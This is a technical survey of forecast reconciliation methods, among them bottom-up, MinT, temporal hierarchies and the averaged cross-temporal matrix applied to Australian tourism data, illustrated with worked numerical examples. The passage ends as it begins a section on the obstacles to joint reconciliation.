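# Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation: making forecasts add up across series and across time

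## Up to 2017: Making forecasts add up in one dimension at a time

Forecast reconciliation is a family of statistical methods that adjust related forecasts so that they add up. Organisations need it because they forecast the same activity at several levels of detail. For example, a national tourism board wants monthly forecasts for each region, because local operators plan their staffing by the month, and annual forecasts for the whole country, because governments plan investment years ahead. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos (2019), in *Cross-temporal coherent forecasts for Australian tourism*, study visitor nights, the nights Australians spend away from home, in 76 regions. The regions group into 27 zones, then 7 states and territories, then one national total, which makes 111 monthly series.

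If the board's forecasters fit a separate model to each series, and again to the quarterly and annual versions of each, the regional forecasts for next January will almost never sum to the national forecast, and the twelve monthly forecasts will almost never sum to the annual one. This happens even when nobody makes a mistake, because aggregation changes which patterns stand out in the data. The national series has a sharp peak every January and a clear upward trend from 2010, while many regional series are so noisy that a model can easily miss both. Annual totals have no seasonal pattern, so the trend is even clearer, but twenty years of data give only twenty observations.

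The actual figures do add up, since the national count is the sum of the regional counts. Forecasts that satisfy the same adding-up rules as the data are *coherent*. The forecaster first makes a separate forecast for each series and frequency. These *base forecasts* generally do not add up, and *reconciliation* adjusts them to make them coherent.

A cross-sectional hierarchy links several series in the same period, such as regions that sum to a country. A temporal hierarchy links one series at several frequencies, such as months that sum to quarters and years. A node is one series in one period at one frequency, for example Sydney in the first quarter. The most detailed nodes form the bottom level, and all other nodes are sums of them. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024) reviews applications in economics, energy, tourism, retail demand and demography.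 Up to 2017, forecasters mostly reconciled either across series or across time.

### The adding-up rules as a matrix

Take a total that splits into two groups, A and B, where A has two members (AA and AB) and B has three (BA, BB and BC). Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, use this structure to set out the notation. It has eight series, five of them at the bottom level. The summing matrix $S$ is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each of the eight series and a column for each of the five:

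| $S$ | AA | AB | BA | BB | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for B has ones under BA, BB and BC, so multiplying it by the bottom-level values gives their sum. The last five rows copy the bottom level. So $y = Sb$, where $b$ holds the bottom-level values and $y$ holds the values of all the series.

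One can also write the rules as expressions that must equal zero. Let $C$ be the top three rows of $S$, and let $U' = (I_3 \mid -C)$, where $I_3$ is the three-by-three identity matrix. Then $U'y = 0$ whenever $y$ adds up. The first of these three equations sets the total minus its five parts to zero. If $\hat y$ is a vector of base forecasts, $U'\hat y$ is generally not zero, and its entries are the three gaps between an aggregate's own forecast and the sum of its parts' forecasts. The constraint form is more convenient when two separate breakdowns share one total, as when a country's GDP is counted once by income and once by expenditure. A summing matrix then has to express some component as the total minus the others, which is correct but no longer resembles the intended hierarchy.

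For time the construction is the same. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, introduced it, and the paper appeared in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2017. A year of quarterly data has seven nodes: the year, two half-years and four quarters. Its summing matrix, for which Di Fonzo and Girolimetto use the letter $R$, has a row for each node and a column for each quarter:

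| $R$ | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quarter 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With monthly data the usual levels are blocks of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 months, which give 28 nodes a year. Five-month blocks are not used because a year does not contain a whole number of them, and most forecasting models cannot handle a fractional seasonal cycle. Four-month blocks do not nest inside six-month blocks, so no single tree diagram can show all the levels, but the matrix can represent them all. Forecasts must also cover whole years. A forecaster who needs six quarters ahead produces two full years of base forecasts at every frequency, reconciles them, and then uses the first six quarters.

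### Forecasting one level only

The older way to make forecasts coherent was to forecast a single level and derive the rest. Bottom-up forecasting models only the bottom-level series and sums their forecasts. Top-down forecasting models only the total and splits its forecast by fixed shares. One standard method for setting the shares, described in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Operator-Valued Kernels* (2026), averages each bottom-level series' share of the total over the training period. Middle-out forecasting models an intermediate level, then sums those forecasts to get the levels above and splits them to get the levels below.

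All of these methods have the form $\tilde y = SG\hat y$. The matrix $G$ converts the base forecasts $\hat y$ into revised bottom-level values, and $S$ sums those values, so the result $\tilde y$ is coherent for any $G$. In the bottom-up method, $G$ has zeros in the columns for aggregates and copies the bottom-level forecasts. In the top-down method, $G$ has the shares in its first column and zeros elsewhere.

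Bottom-up forecasting loses none of the detail in the data, but it relies on many series that may be very noisy. Top-down forecasting needs only one model, on a smooth series, but the total contains no information about how the regions differ. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos add that a forecaster who models one level depends entirely on that level's model being right, and that both approaches ignore correlations between series. Neither approach is always bad. They cite a 2013 study by Wan and colleagues in which bottom-up forecasts of arrivals in Hong Kong beat direct forecasts of the total.

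### Least squares over all levels

Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, proposed forecasting every series at every level and then combining all the forecasts by regression. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, trace the mathematics to work that Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade published in 1942 on the precision of the components of national accounts, which Byron recast in 1978 as a constrained optimisation problem. One large difference, they point out, is that a forecaster later learns whether the adjusted forecasts were any better, whereas nobody ever learns the true values behind a set of national accounts.

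The idea is to find the coherent set of numbers that lies closest to the base forecasts, where closeness takes account of how reliable each forecast is. Reliability enters through the error covariance matrix $W$, the table of variances and covariances of the base forecast errors. In its summing-matrix form the solution is

$$\tilde y = S\,(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\,\hat y .$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Multiplying the base forecasts by $W^{-1}$ gives less weight to those with large errors and accounts for correlations between errors. Multiplying by $S'$ then sums, for each bottom-level node, the weighted forecasts of every node that contains it. These sums overlap because the national forecast contributes to all regions. The inverse in the middle separates them, leaving one estimate for each bottom-level node. Multiplying by $S$ adds these estimates up to give forecasts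 for every node.

In the constraint form, let $H'$ stand for whichever constraint matrix applies, such as $U'$ above. The same solution is then

$$\tilde y = \hat y - WH\,(H'WH)^{-1}H'\hat y .$$

Here $H'\hat y$ is the list of gaps. The matrix $H'WH$ is the covariance matrix of those gaps, so multiplying by its inverse puts them on a common scale and accounts for overlap among them. $WH$ holds the covariances between each forecast's error and each gap, and it determines how much of the correction goes to each node. The formula starts from the base forecasts and subtracts a share of the gaps. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto show that the two forms give identical answers. In the eight-series example, the constraint form takes less computation because it inverts only one three-by-three matrix, while the summing form inverts $W$ and then a five-by-five matrix.

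Suppose the base forecasts are 100 for a country and 60 and 30 for its two regions, which leaves a gap of 10. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the formula divides the gap into three equal parts, lowering the country to 96.7 and raising the regions to 63.3 and 33.3, so that the forecasts add up to within rounding. Nguyen and colleagues derive the general rule for this hierarchy, in which each reconciled forecast is two-thirds the direct forecast and one-third the indirect forecast, which is the value the other two forecasts imply. For the country, the indirect forecast is 60 + 30 = 90, and two-thirds of 100 plus one-third of 90 is 96.7.

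With the identity matrix, reconciliation never increases the total squared error. The actual values always add up, so they form a point on the plane of coherent values, and moving a forecast from off the plane to the nearest point on it brings the forecast closer to every point on the plane. But the error at an individual node can increase. If the regions in the example actually record 60 and 30, their base forecasts were perfect and reconciliation makes them worse. The total squared error still falls, from 100 to about 67, because the national forecast improves by more than the regional ones worsen.

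### The minimum-trace result

In principle, Hyndman and colleagues' regression required a different matrix, the covariance of the "reconciliation errors", which are the differences between the base forecasts and the values they would be expected to take if they were coherent. Nobody can estimate that matrix from data, so in practice they used the identity matrix. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) solved this problem in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*. Their result had circulated as a working paper since 2015, so the temporal work of that year could already draw on it.

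They asked which $G$ makes the reconciled errors smallest. For any $G$ that satisfies the condition below, the covariance matrix of the reconciled errors is $SGWG'S'$. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the sum of the error variances of all nodes. The $G$ that minimises this trace is $(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}$, so the method is called minimum trace, or MinT. This is the matrix in the projection formula, with $W$ now the covariance of the ordinary base forecast errors, which a forecaster can estimate from past errors. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) still describes MinT as the state of the art for single-number forecasts.

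The minimisation is subject to the constraint $SGS = S$, which means that reconciliation must leave forecasts unchanged if they already add up. The constraint also keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased. If the base forecasts are unbiased, they equal some coherent set of values $Sb$ on average, so the reconciled forecasts average $SGSb = Sb$. Bottom-up forecasting satisfies the constraint, but top-down forecasting does not, because it replaces any regional pattern in the forecasts with fixed shares.

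Top-down forecasts can be unbiased, although many later papers state that they never are. Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two series respond equally to a common influence. Each series then has an expected value of exactly half the total, so splitting an unbiased forecast of the total in half gives unbiased forecasts of both. The condition is therefore sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary.

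Under these assumptions, reconciliation does not increase the expected squared error at any node, because the amount the formula subtracts from each variance cannot be negative. In the example of the country and its two regions, if the base forecast errors are uncorrelated with variances of 4 for the country and 5 and 1 for the regions, the gap has a variance of 10. The formula divides the gap in proportion to these variances, with four-tenths going to the country, five-tenths to the first region and one-tenth to the second. The reconciled forecasts are 96, 65 and 31, and the error variances fall to 2.4, 2.5 and 0.9.

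That guarantee requires the true $W$, which no forecaster has. It also requires unbiased base forecasts, which Nguyen and colleagues call "a very strong requirement". The forecasts must be unbiased given the whole history of *all* the series, so that nothing in any region's past could help to predict the errors of any other region's forecast. Nearly every empirical study uses models fitted to one series at a time, which don't meet this requirement whenever one region's past helps to predict another's future.

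To measure how much accuracy this loses, they simulated a total and two parts driven by a common hidden influence, and forecast each series from its own history using the exact parameters. The sum of the three mean squared errors was 8.600 for the base forecasts, 8.583 after reconciliation with the identity matrix and 8.569 with minimum trace, a reduction of less than half a per cent. A regression of the outcomes on all three base forecasts, which drops the unbiasedness assumption, reached 8.484. Then they gave one part a forecast that anticipated the hidden influence. Minimum trace cut the sum from 7.776 to 4.343, against a theoretical minimum of 4, which the regression reached. These results suggest that most of the possible gain from reconciliation comes from using the adding-up rule to spread information that one forecast contains and the others lack.

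### Four choices for the error covariance matrix

Since $W$ has to come from somewhere, practice has settled on four main options.

Using the identity matrix assumes that every node is equally uncertain. This requires no data, but a national total normally has much larger errors than a single region.

With structural weights, each diagonal entry of $W$ is the number of bottom-level nodes that the corresponding node contains. The diagonal is 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the quarterly hierarchy and 5, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the eight-series hierarchy. These weights are justified if bottom-level errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, because the variance of a sum then grows with the number of terms. This method also needs no past errors, so it works even when the annual forecast is a manager's judgement.

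Variance weighting uses a diagonal matrix containing each node's estimated error variance. The estimates come from the in-sample residuals, which are the fitted models' one-step-ahead errors on their training data.

Shrinkage keeps the covariances as well. The full sample matrix $\hat W_1$ of the residuals is noisy when there are many series, and with fewer time periods than series one cannot invert it at all. The remedy is to average it with its own diagonal,

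$$W = \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat W_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\hat W_1 ,$$

which leaves the variances as they are and pulls the covariances towards zero. The forecaster computes $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, from the data: the noisier the estimated correlations are relative to their size, the closer it is to 1.

The table applies all four to the country and its two regions, with base forecasts of 100, 60 and 30. In the last row, the two regions' errors also have a covariance of 1 after shrinkage.

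| Choice | Variances in $W$ | Country | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1, 1, 1 | 96.7 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Structural | 2, 1, 1 | 95.0 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Variance | 4, 5, 1 | 96.0 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Shrinkage | 4, 5, 1, with covariance | 96.7 | 65.0 | 31.7 |

The covariance matters because regional errors in the same direction add up in the regional sum. This makes the sum less reliable, so the national forecast moves less than under variance weights.

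For forecasts several steps ahead, forecasters usually assume that $W$ changes between horizons only by a constant factor, which cancels out of the formula. Su (2025) reports that current practice is still to estimate $W$ from one-step errors, shrink it towards the diagonal and scale it in this way.

The best option depends on the dimension. Structural weights assume equal variances among the bottom-level series, which is implausible across regions because those series differ enormously in size and character. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos therefore do not use structural weights there. Correlations between neighbouring regions are worth estimating, however, and monthly data usually give enough observations for a shrunken estimate. The Australian hierarchy has 6,216 distinct variances and covariances, far too many to estimate freely from a couple of hundred months but manageable with shrinkage.

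The situation is almost reversed in the time dimension. The four quarters of a year belong to the same series, so it is reasonable to give them the same error variance. Covariances are hard to estimate because each year supplies only one observation of the whole hierarchy. Twenty years of monthly data give 20 observations for estimating a 28-by-28 covariance matrix, so the estimate cannot be inverted. Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore used only diagonal matrices: structural weights, variance weights with a separate estimate for every node, and a version with one variance for each frequency. They mention shrinkage as an alternative but note that it doesn't help where a forecast has no past errors. Estimating covariances across both dimensions together is harder, and researchers took it up only later.

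### Why accuracy improves too

Many organisations would reconcile their forecasts for consistency alone. The gain in accuracy comes from combining forecasts. Each reconciled forecast is a weighted combination of forecasts from models fitted to the data at different scales, and forecasters have known since Bates and Granger (1969) that such combinations tend to have smaller errors than the individual forecasts. In a temporal hierarchy, the annual model contributes the trend, and the monthly model contributes the seasonal pattern and is estimated from more observations.

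Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested this explanation by simulation. They generated monthly series from a model that earlier researchers had fitted to the Belgian public deficit, and varied how much the forecaster knew. With the exact model at every frequency, reconciliation changed almost nothing. When software chose the model from only four years of data, reconciliation cut the annual root mean squared error by 66%; with forty years, it cut the error by 0.4%. In another variant, the forecasting models came from the wrong family at every frequency except the annual one. With twelve or more years of data, bottom-up forecasts then had annual errors 69% to 150% larger than the base forecasts, because the monthly models missed the trend. The errors of the reconciled annual forecasts stayed within 2% of the base, and the monthly forecasts improved by 7% to 17%. Reconciliation therefore helped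 most when the models were bad or the samples short, and did little harm when the models were good.

To compare methods on real data one needs a measure that does not let the largest series dominate. The usual one in this field is the relative MSE. For each series and each forecast origin (the date from which one forecasts), divide the method's mean squared error by that of the base forecasts, and then average the ratios geometrically:

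$$\text{relative MSE} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{q}\frac{\text{MSE}_t^{\text{method}}}{\text{MSE}_t^{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/q},$$

where $q$ is the number of origins; a second geometric mean runs across series. A value of 0.95 means an error 5% lower than that of the base forecasts. The geometric mean treats gains and losses symmetrically: a halved error and a doubled error average to 1, where an ordinary mean would give 1.25.

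Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested temporal hierarchies on 1,428 monthly and 756 quarterly series from the M3 competition, a public forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. They held back the last 18 months or 8 quarters of each series as a test and made base forecasts at every frequency with two automatic model families: exponential smoothing, which weights recent observations most heavily, and ARIMA, which regresses a series on its own past values and past errors. They measured accuracy with the same kind of ratio as above, but with absolute errors in place of squared ones. On the monthly series, reconciliation with structural weights cut the relative absolute error by 7.4% for exponential smoothing and 11.5% for ARIMA, averaged over the six frequencies. Annual forecasts improved by 25.1% and 33.4%, but monthly ones by only 3.9% and 3.4%.

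Much of the annual gain has little to do with reconciliation, since summing the monthly forecasts alone improved the annual ones by 19.6% and 28.6%. An annual model fitted to a handful of observations is easy to improve on. Reconciliation has a clearer advantage at frequencies between monthly and annual. With exponential smoothing, summing the monthly forecasts (bottom-up) made the quarterly forecasts 2.4% worse than the base forecasts, while reconciliation with structural weights made them 2.8% better.

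Results for the 756 quarterly series were more mixed. With ARIMA base forecasts, structural weights made the quarterly forecasts 5.5% worse, while using one estimated variance per frequency made them 1.1% better. On the competition's own percentage error measure, the best reconciled monthly forecasts (13.61%) narrowly beat the best original entry (13.85%), but the best reconciled quarterly forecasts (9.70%) were well behind the best original entry (8.96%).

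The same paper includes an example with thirteen weekly series on UK emergency departments from November 2010 to June 2015. Reconciliation lowered the annual error by 42.9%, but this figure is based on a single annual forecast for each series, from models fitted to only about three annual totals. For weekly forecasts one to thirteen weeks ahead, errors averaged over 40 forecast origins fell by between 16% and 19%.

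## 2018 to 2019: Why one reconciliation after the other can fail, and a repair by averaging

By 2017 a tourism board could make its regional forecasts add up to the national forecast, or make each series' monthly forecasts add up to the annual one, but it had no method that did both. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos point out that either method alone also produces many forecasts that nobody needs. Reconciling weekly data across regions yields a weekly forecast for the whole country, while national policymakers need long-term figures. A temporal hierarchy for a single region yields a very long-term forecast that is little use to local operators. The board mostly wants long-term national forecasts and short-term regional ones, and linking these takes both kinds of reconciliation.

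The obvious remedy is sequential reconciliation, which means reconciling in one dimension and then in the other, once each.

### An early sequence: electricity in five bank branches

In *Cross-temporal aggregation*, published in 2020 but circulated since 2018, Spiliotis, Petropoulos and colleagues tried a sequence of this kind on the electricity use of five bank branches in Athens. The hierarchy has 21 series: the bank, its five branches, and three uses of electricity in each branch (heating and cooling, lighting, and devices on backup power such as cameras and safes). The data are 1,612 hourly observations covering nine and a half weeks from January to March 2012.

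Their temporal step was a forecast combination rather than a reconciliation. For each series they estimated a weekly profile of 168 hours and subtracted it, then averaged the remainder over blocks of several lengths, such as 2, 6 and 24 hours. They fitted simple exponential smoothing to each version of the series. The hourly forecast was the median of the resulting levels plus the weekly profile. A badly fitted model at one block length has little effect on the median.

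Subtracting the profile first mattered a great deal. Averaging over blocks flattens the daily peaks, which energy managers care about most because they affect prices and the stability of the system. The original version of the algorithm, which leaves the profile in, had errors a third larger than those of the benchmark, which was simple exponential smoothing with the weekly profile removed and no averaging over blocks.

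In the cross-sectional step that followed, they made the 21 forecasts for each hour add up in three alternative ways: bottom-up, top-down, and least squares with equal weights. Over all levels and horizons up to a week, the mean absolute error was 19.7% below the benchmark with least squares, 14.8% with top-down and 13.9% with bottom-up. Top-down was slightly more accurate than least squares for the bank as a whole, but least squares was clearly best for the individual uses within a branch, with an error 21.1% below the benchmark against 11.2% for top-down. Least squares also reduced bias, meaning consistent over- or under-forecasting, by 58.8%, and the reduction was larger for the last two days of the week than for the first two.

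This is a small sample. The test period is the last two weeks, and the forecast origin moves one hour at a time, so successive forecasts cover almost the same hours. The paper also tests the temporal step alone on the 2,184 monthly and quarterly series of the M3 competition, where it cut the mean absolute error by 8.3% relative to ordinary exponential smoothing. This test is broader but involves no hierarchy of series.

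Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos cite the 2018 version of the electricity study as an example of sequential reconciliation that does not ensure coherence in both dimensions. The risk is slight in that study because it produces a single set of hourly forecasts, and daily figures are their sums. The problem appears when the temporal step also produces separate forecasts for days, quarters or years, as a temporal hierarchy does. In 2019, Yagli and colleagues applied sequences of this kind, in both orders, to simulated solar power data from California (Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, 2022, *Enhancements in cross-temporal forecast reconciliation, with an application to solar irradiance forecasts*).

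### How the second step undoes the first

The example is a country (Total) with two regions, X and Y, and forecasts for one year and its two halves. Each cell of the table lists the forecasts for the year, the first half and the second half, in that order.

| Stage | Total | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 107, 51, 50 | 60, 28, 29 | 41, 20, 18 |
| After the temporal step | 105, 53, 52 | 59, 29, 30 | 40, 21, 19 |
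| After the cross-sectional step | 99, 52, 51 | 59, 30, 31 | 40, 22, 20 |
| With one averaged matrix instead | 101, 51, 50 | 60, 29.5, 30.5 | 41, 21.5, 19.5 |

The base forecasts don't add up across series or across time. For the Total, the annual forecast exceeds the sum of the two halves by 6, and for each region it exceeds the sum by 3. Temporal reconciliation with equal weights subtracts a third of each gap from the annual forecast and adds a third to each half-year forecast. Every series then adds up over time, but the regions still fall short of the Total by 6 for the year (105 against 59 + 40) and by 3 in each half.

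The cross-sectional step has to close these gaps. Suppose the half-year forecasts again have equal weights, but the annual models for X and Y have fitted the past so closely that their estimated error variances are negligible compared with the Total's. The reconciliation formula then closes the annual gap by changing only the Total, to 99, and leaves X and Y at 59 and 40. The regions now add up to the Total in every period, but the half-year forecasts do not add up to the annual ones. They sum to 103 for the Total, 61 for X and 42 for Y, while the annual forecasts are 99, 59 and 40.

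After the temporal step, the gaps add up over time, 3 + 3 = 6, because each gap is a difference between forecasts that add up over time. The cross-sectional step closes each gap by splitting it among the three series. If it split every gap in the same proportions, the adjustments would also add up over time, and the forecasts would stay temporally coherent. Here it lowers the Total by a third of each half-year gap, or 1 + 1 = 2 over the year, but by all of the annual gap, which is 6. The difference of 4 is the discrepancy between 99 and 103.

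With real data the split almost always differs between frequencies. The summing matrix is the same for months, quarters and years, but the error covariance matrix comes from the residuals of different models. A region's visitor numbers may be erratic from month to month but steady from year to year. Twenty years of data also give 240 monthly residuals but only 20 annual ones, so the shrinkage estimator will usually pull the annual covariances much closer to zero than the monthly ones. The estimated weights would therefore differ even if the true ones were identical.

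Reversing the order would work in this example because the temporal step uses the same weights for all three series. When the forecaster estimates each series' temporal weights from its own residuals, the weights differ between series, and the reversed order loses coherence across regions instead. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto later proved conditions under which two steps are enough.

### Averaging the reconciliation matrices

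Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos proposed a repair that keeps the two separate methods and changes only how the second one uses its weights. It has three steps:

1. Reconcile each series over time through its own temporal hierarchy.
2. For each frequency, compute the matrix that reconciles the forecasts across series, using the error covariance matrix of that frequency.
3. Average these matrices with equal weights, and apply the average to the forecasts from step 1 at every frequency.

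For monthly data there are six frequencies and so six matrices to average. To write this down, let $\check Y$ be the table of forecasts after step 1, with a row for each series and a column for each period. Let $U'$ be the cross-sectional constraint matrix from the previous section, so that $U'y = 0$ whenever the regions add up. For frequency $k$, the matrix in step 2 is the constraint form of the reconciliation formula,

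$$M^{[k]} = I - W^{[k]}U\,(U'W^{[k]}U)^{-1}U' ,$$

and with $p$ frequencies the final forecasts are

$$\tilde Y = \bar M \check Y, \qquad \bar M = \frac{1}{p}\sum_k M^{[k]} .$$

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, in their 2020 paper, give a short proof that $\tilde Y$ is coherent in both directions. For the series, multiply $M^{[k]}$ by $U'$:

$$U'M^{[k]} = U' - U'W^{[k]}U\,(U'W^{[k]}U)^{-1}U' = U' - U' = 0 .$$

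This holds at every frequency whatever the weights, so it also holds for the average, and $U'\tilde Y = U'\bar M\check Y = 0$. In other words, each $M^{[k]}$ turns any set of forecasts into one that adds up across regions, and an average of such sets also adds up.

For time, let $Z'$ be the temporal constraint matrix, which plays the part of $U'$ for months and years. Step 1 ensures that $Z'\check Y' = 0$, where $\check Y'$ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Then

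$$Z'\tilde Y' = Z'\check Y'\,\bar M' = 0\cdot\bar M' = 0 .$$

If the column for the year equals the sum of the columns for its two halves, multiplying all three columns by the same matrix preserves that equality. In the plain sequence, each frequency has its own matrix, so this argument does not apply.

In the example there are two frequencies. The half-year matrix, the annual matrix and their average are

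$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&-1\\1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\bar M=\frac16\begin{pmatrix}2&4&4\\1&5&-1\\1&-1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying the average to the annual forecasts of 105, 59 and 40 gives a Total of (2 × 105 + 4 × 59 + 4 × 40) / 6 = 101, with 60 for X and 41 for Y. The Total now moves by two-thirds of the gap in every period, and each region moves by one-sixth. The result, in the last row of the table, adds up across the regions (60 + 41 = 101) and over the year (51 + 50 = 101).

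Step 3 has to use the forecasts from step 1. Applying $\bar M$ to the output of step 2 would leave the discrepancy between 99 and 103 in place, because $\bar M$ doesn't change forecasts that already add up across the regions. This property also means that the averaged matrix satisfies the condition $SGS = S$ from the previous section, so it keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased.

With averaging, no frequency gets its own weights. In the example, the annual error variances implied that the forecasts for X and Y should not change, but averaging moves X from 59 to 60 and Y from 40 to 41. The averaged matrix is a compromise and is not guaranteed to be optimal at any frequency. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos justify the equal weights by arguing that they require no further estimation and that fixed weights have a good record in the literature on combining forecasts.

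Di Fonzo and Girolimetto object to several details of the averaging, including the equal weights. These give the annual matrix, which applies to one set of forecasts a year, the same weight as the monthly matrix, which applies to twelve. They suggest weighting each matrix by the number of periods it covers in a year. With monthly data, the monthly matrix would get a weight of 12/28 and the annual one 1/28. In the example, this changes the annual Total from 101 to 101.7.

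The order of the steps also affects the answer. Reconciling across series first and over time second gives an annual Total of 100.3 in the example. For forecasts of Australian GDP, the results from the two orders differed by −0.3% to +0.4%. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto consider this a weakness, since a forecaster has no principled reason to prefer one order. They suggest choosing whichever result is closer to the base forecasts.

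Their other objection concerns quantities that cannot be negative, such as visitor nights. Least-squares adjustments can push a small forecast below zero. The usual remedy is to solve the problem numerically while forbidding negative values, but a numerical solver returns only a set of forecasts, not the matrix needed for averaging.

### The tourism experiment

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos tested the method on the 111 monthly series of Australian visitor nights from January 1998 to December 2017, holding back the last 72 months. They chose and fitted a model for each series using data up to the end of 2011, forecast the next twelve months and reconciled the forecasts. They then added one month of data and repeated the whole process, continuing until they had 61 forecast origins. They did this once with exponential smoothing and once with ARIMA, choosing among the candidates in each family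 with a standard criterion that penalises complicated models.

For the temporal step they compared variance weights, structural weights and no reconciliation. Across series they compared variance weights, shrinkage and no reconciliation, and they ran each weighted version with and without averaging. The table shows the relative MSE with variance weights over time and shrinkage across series, the best of the fully coherent combinations. The regional columns cover the 76 bottom-level series.

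| Method | Exponential smoothing, all series | Exponential smoothing, regions | ARIMA, all series | ARIMA, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cross-sectional only | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.934 | 0.930 |
| Temporal only | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| Sequence, not coherent over time | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.916 |
| Averaged matrix, fully coherent | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.921 | 0.919 |

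The fully coherent forecasts had errors 3.2% lower than the base forecasts with exponential smoothing and 7.9% lower with ARIMA. Cross-sectional reconciliation alone achieved most of that gain, and adding the temporal dimension and the averaging lowered the error by a further 1.4% in both model families. Compared with temporal reconciliation alone, the fully coherent forecasts lowered the error by a further 1.4% with exponential smoothing and 5.0% with ARIMA.

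In this experiment, using the averaged matrix to make the forecasts coherent changed accuracy by at most 0.003 in either direction compared with the plain sequence. This depended on doing the temporal step first. When an averaged matrix was applied to base forecasts that had not been reconciled over time, it did worse than the separate matrices (0.944 against 0.934 with ARIMA), and the resulting forecasts were still not coherent over time.

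The choice of weights across regions mattered more than the averaging. With variance weights, which ignore correlations between regions, the fully coherent forecasts scored 0.976 and 0.945 over all series, against 0.968 and 0.921 with shrinkage. Structural temporal weights gave 0.970 and 0.923, so the choice of temporal weights hardly mattered.

The paper concludes that temporal reconciliation brings the biggest gains in accuracy, but its table does not really support this. With exponential smoothing, temporal and cross-sectional reconciliation alone tie at 0.982, and with ARIMA, cross-sectional reconciliation alone is well ahead, at 0.934 against 0.969. Temporal reconciliation is ahead only with exponential smoothing, and only when cross-sectional reconciliation uses variance weights (0.982 against 0.992). The accuracy measure may also understate the gains from temporal reconciliation, because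 it covers the twelve monthly forecasts of each series, whereas earlier tests of temporal hierarchies found by far the largest improvements in annual forecasts.

To test whether the differences were due to chance, they ranked the 15 combinations by error and applied the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, which compare average ranks without assuming a distribution for the errors. Forecasts without reconciliation were significantly worse than all the others. With exponential smoothing, the averaged method was significantly better than every alternative over all series, with an average rank of 6.45 against 6.78 for the sequential method. With ARIMA, the two did not differ significantly, at 6.40 and 6.43. The tests treat the series as independent, but the state and national series are sums of the regional ones, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of these results.

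The paper also measures how incoherent the plain sequence was, by subtracting the sum of the monthly forecasts from the annual forecast of each series at one forecast origin. Without temporal reconciliation, the discrepancies ran to about 2,000, in units in which the national total is roughly 300,000 a year. Reconciling across regions reduced them somewhat, even though it imposes no rule about time. The sequence reduced them to about 150 with variance weights and 200 with structural weights, and the averaged matrix reduced them to zero. What remained after the sequence was less than 0.1% of the national total, but a discrepancy of 150 would still be noticeable in the smaller regions, some of which record only a few thousand a year.

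### Aligned decisions ahead of accuracy

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos call the gains in accuracy small, as they expected, because reconciling each dimension separately had already removed much of the incoherence. They argue that accuracy is "in fact secondary to the managerial implications". If a government plans investment from one forecast and regional operators hire staff from another, their plans rest on different views of the future, even when both forecasts are reasonably accurate. With a single coherent set of forecasts, the staffing plan for January and the long-term training plan start from the same numbers, as do the plans of a hotel, its parent chain and the regional tourism board.

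They also argue that reconciliation can combine information held in different parts of an organisation. A national forecaster can use economic indicators and expert panels, while a regional operator knows its own customers but has data too noisy for such indicators to help. Reconciliation accepts base forecasts from any source, including human judgement, and each forecast influences all the others through the weights. The units don't need to meet, negotiate or share their models, so this is cheaper and faster than changing how the organisation works, which is the usual advice for breaking down barriers between departments.

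This case is reasonable, but the paper does not test it. The experiment measured forecast errors, and all of its base forecasts came from the past values of each series, so it had no expert panels or economic indicators to blend. Nobody observed whether planners made better decisions with coherent forecasts, or whether they used the reconciled numbers at all. The paper also does not discuss a drawback of sharing one forecast, which is that when it is wrong, every department is wrong in the same direction, whereas some of the errors in separate forecasts might offset one another.

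### Two obstacles to a joint solution

Averaging is a workaround, and was presented as one. The natural alternative is to treat every series at every frequency as part of a single large hierarchy and reconcile it in one step, but the paper that proposed averaging describes two obstacles to this.

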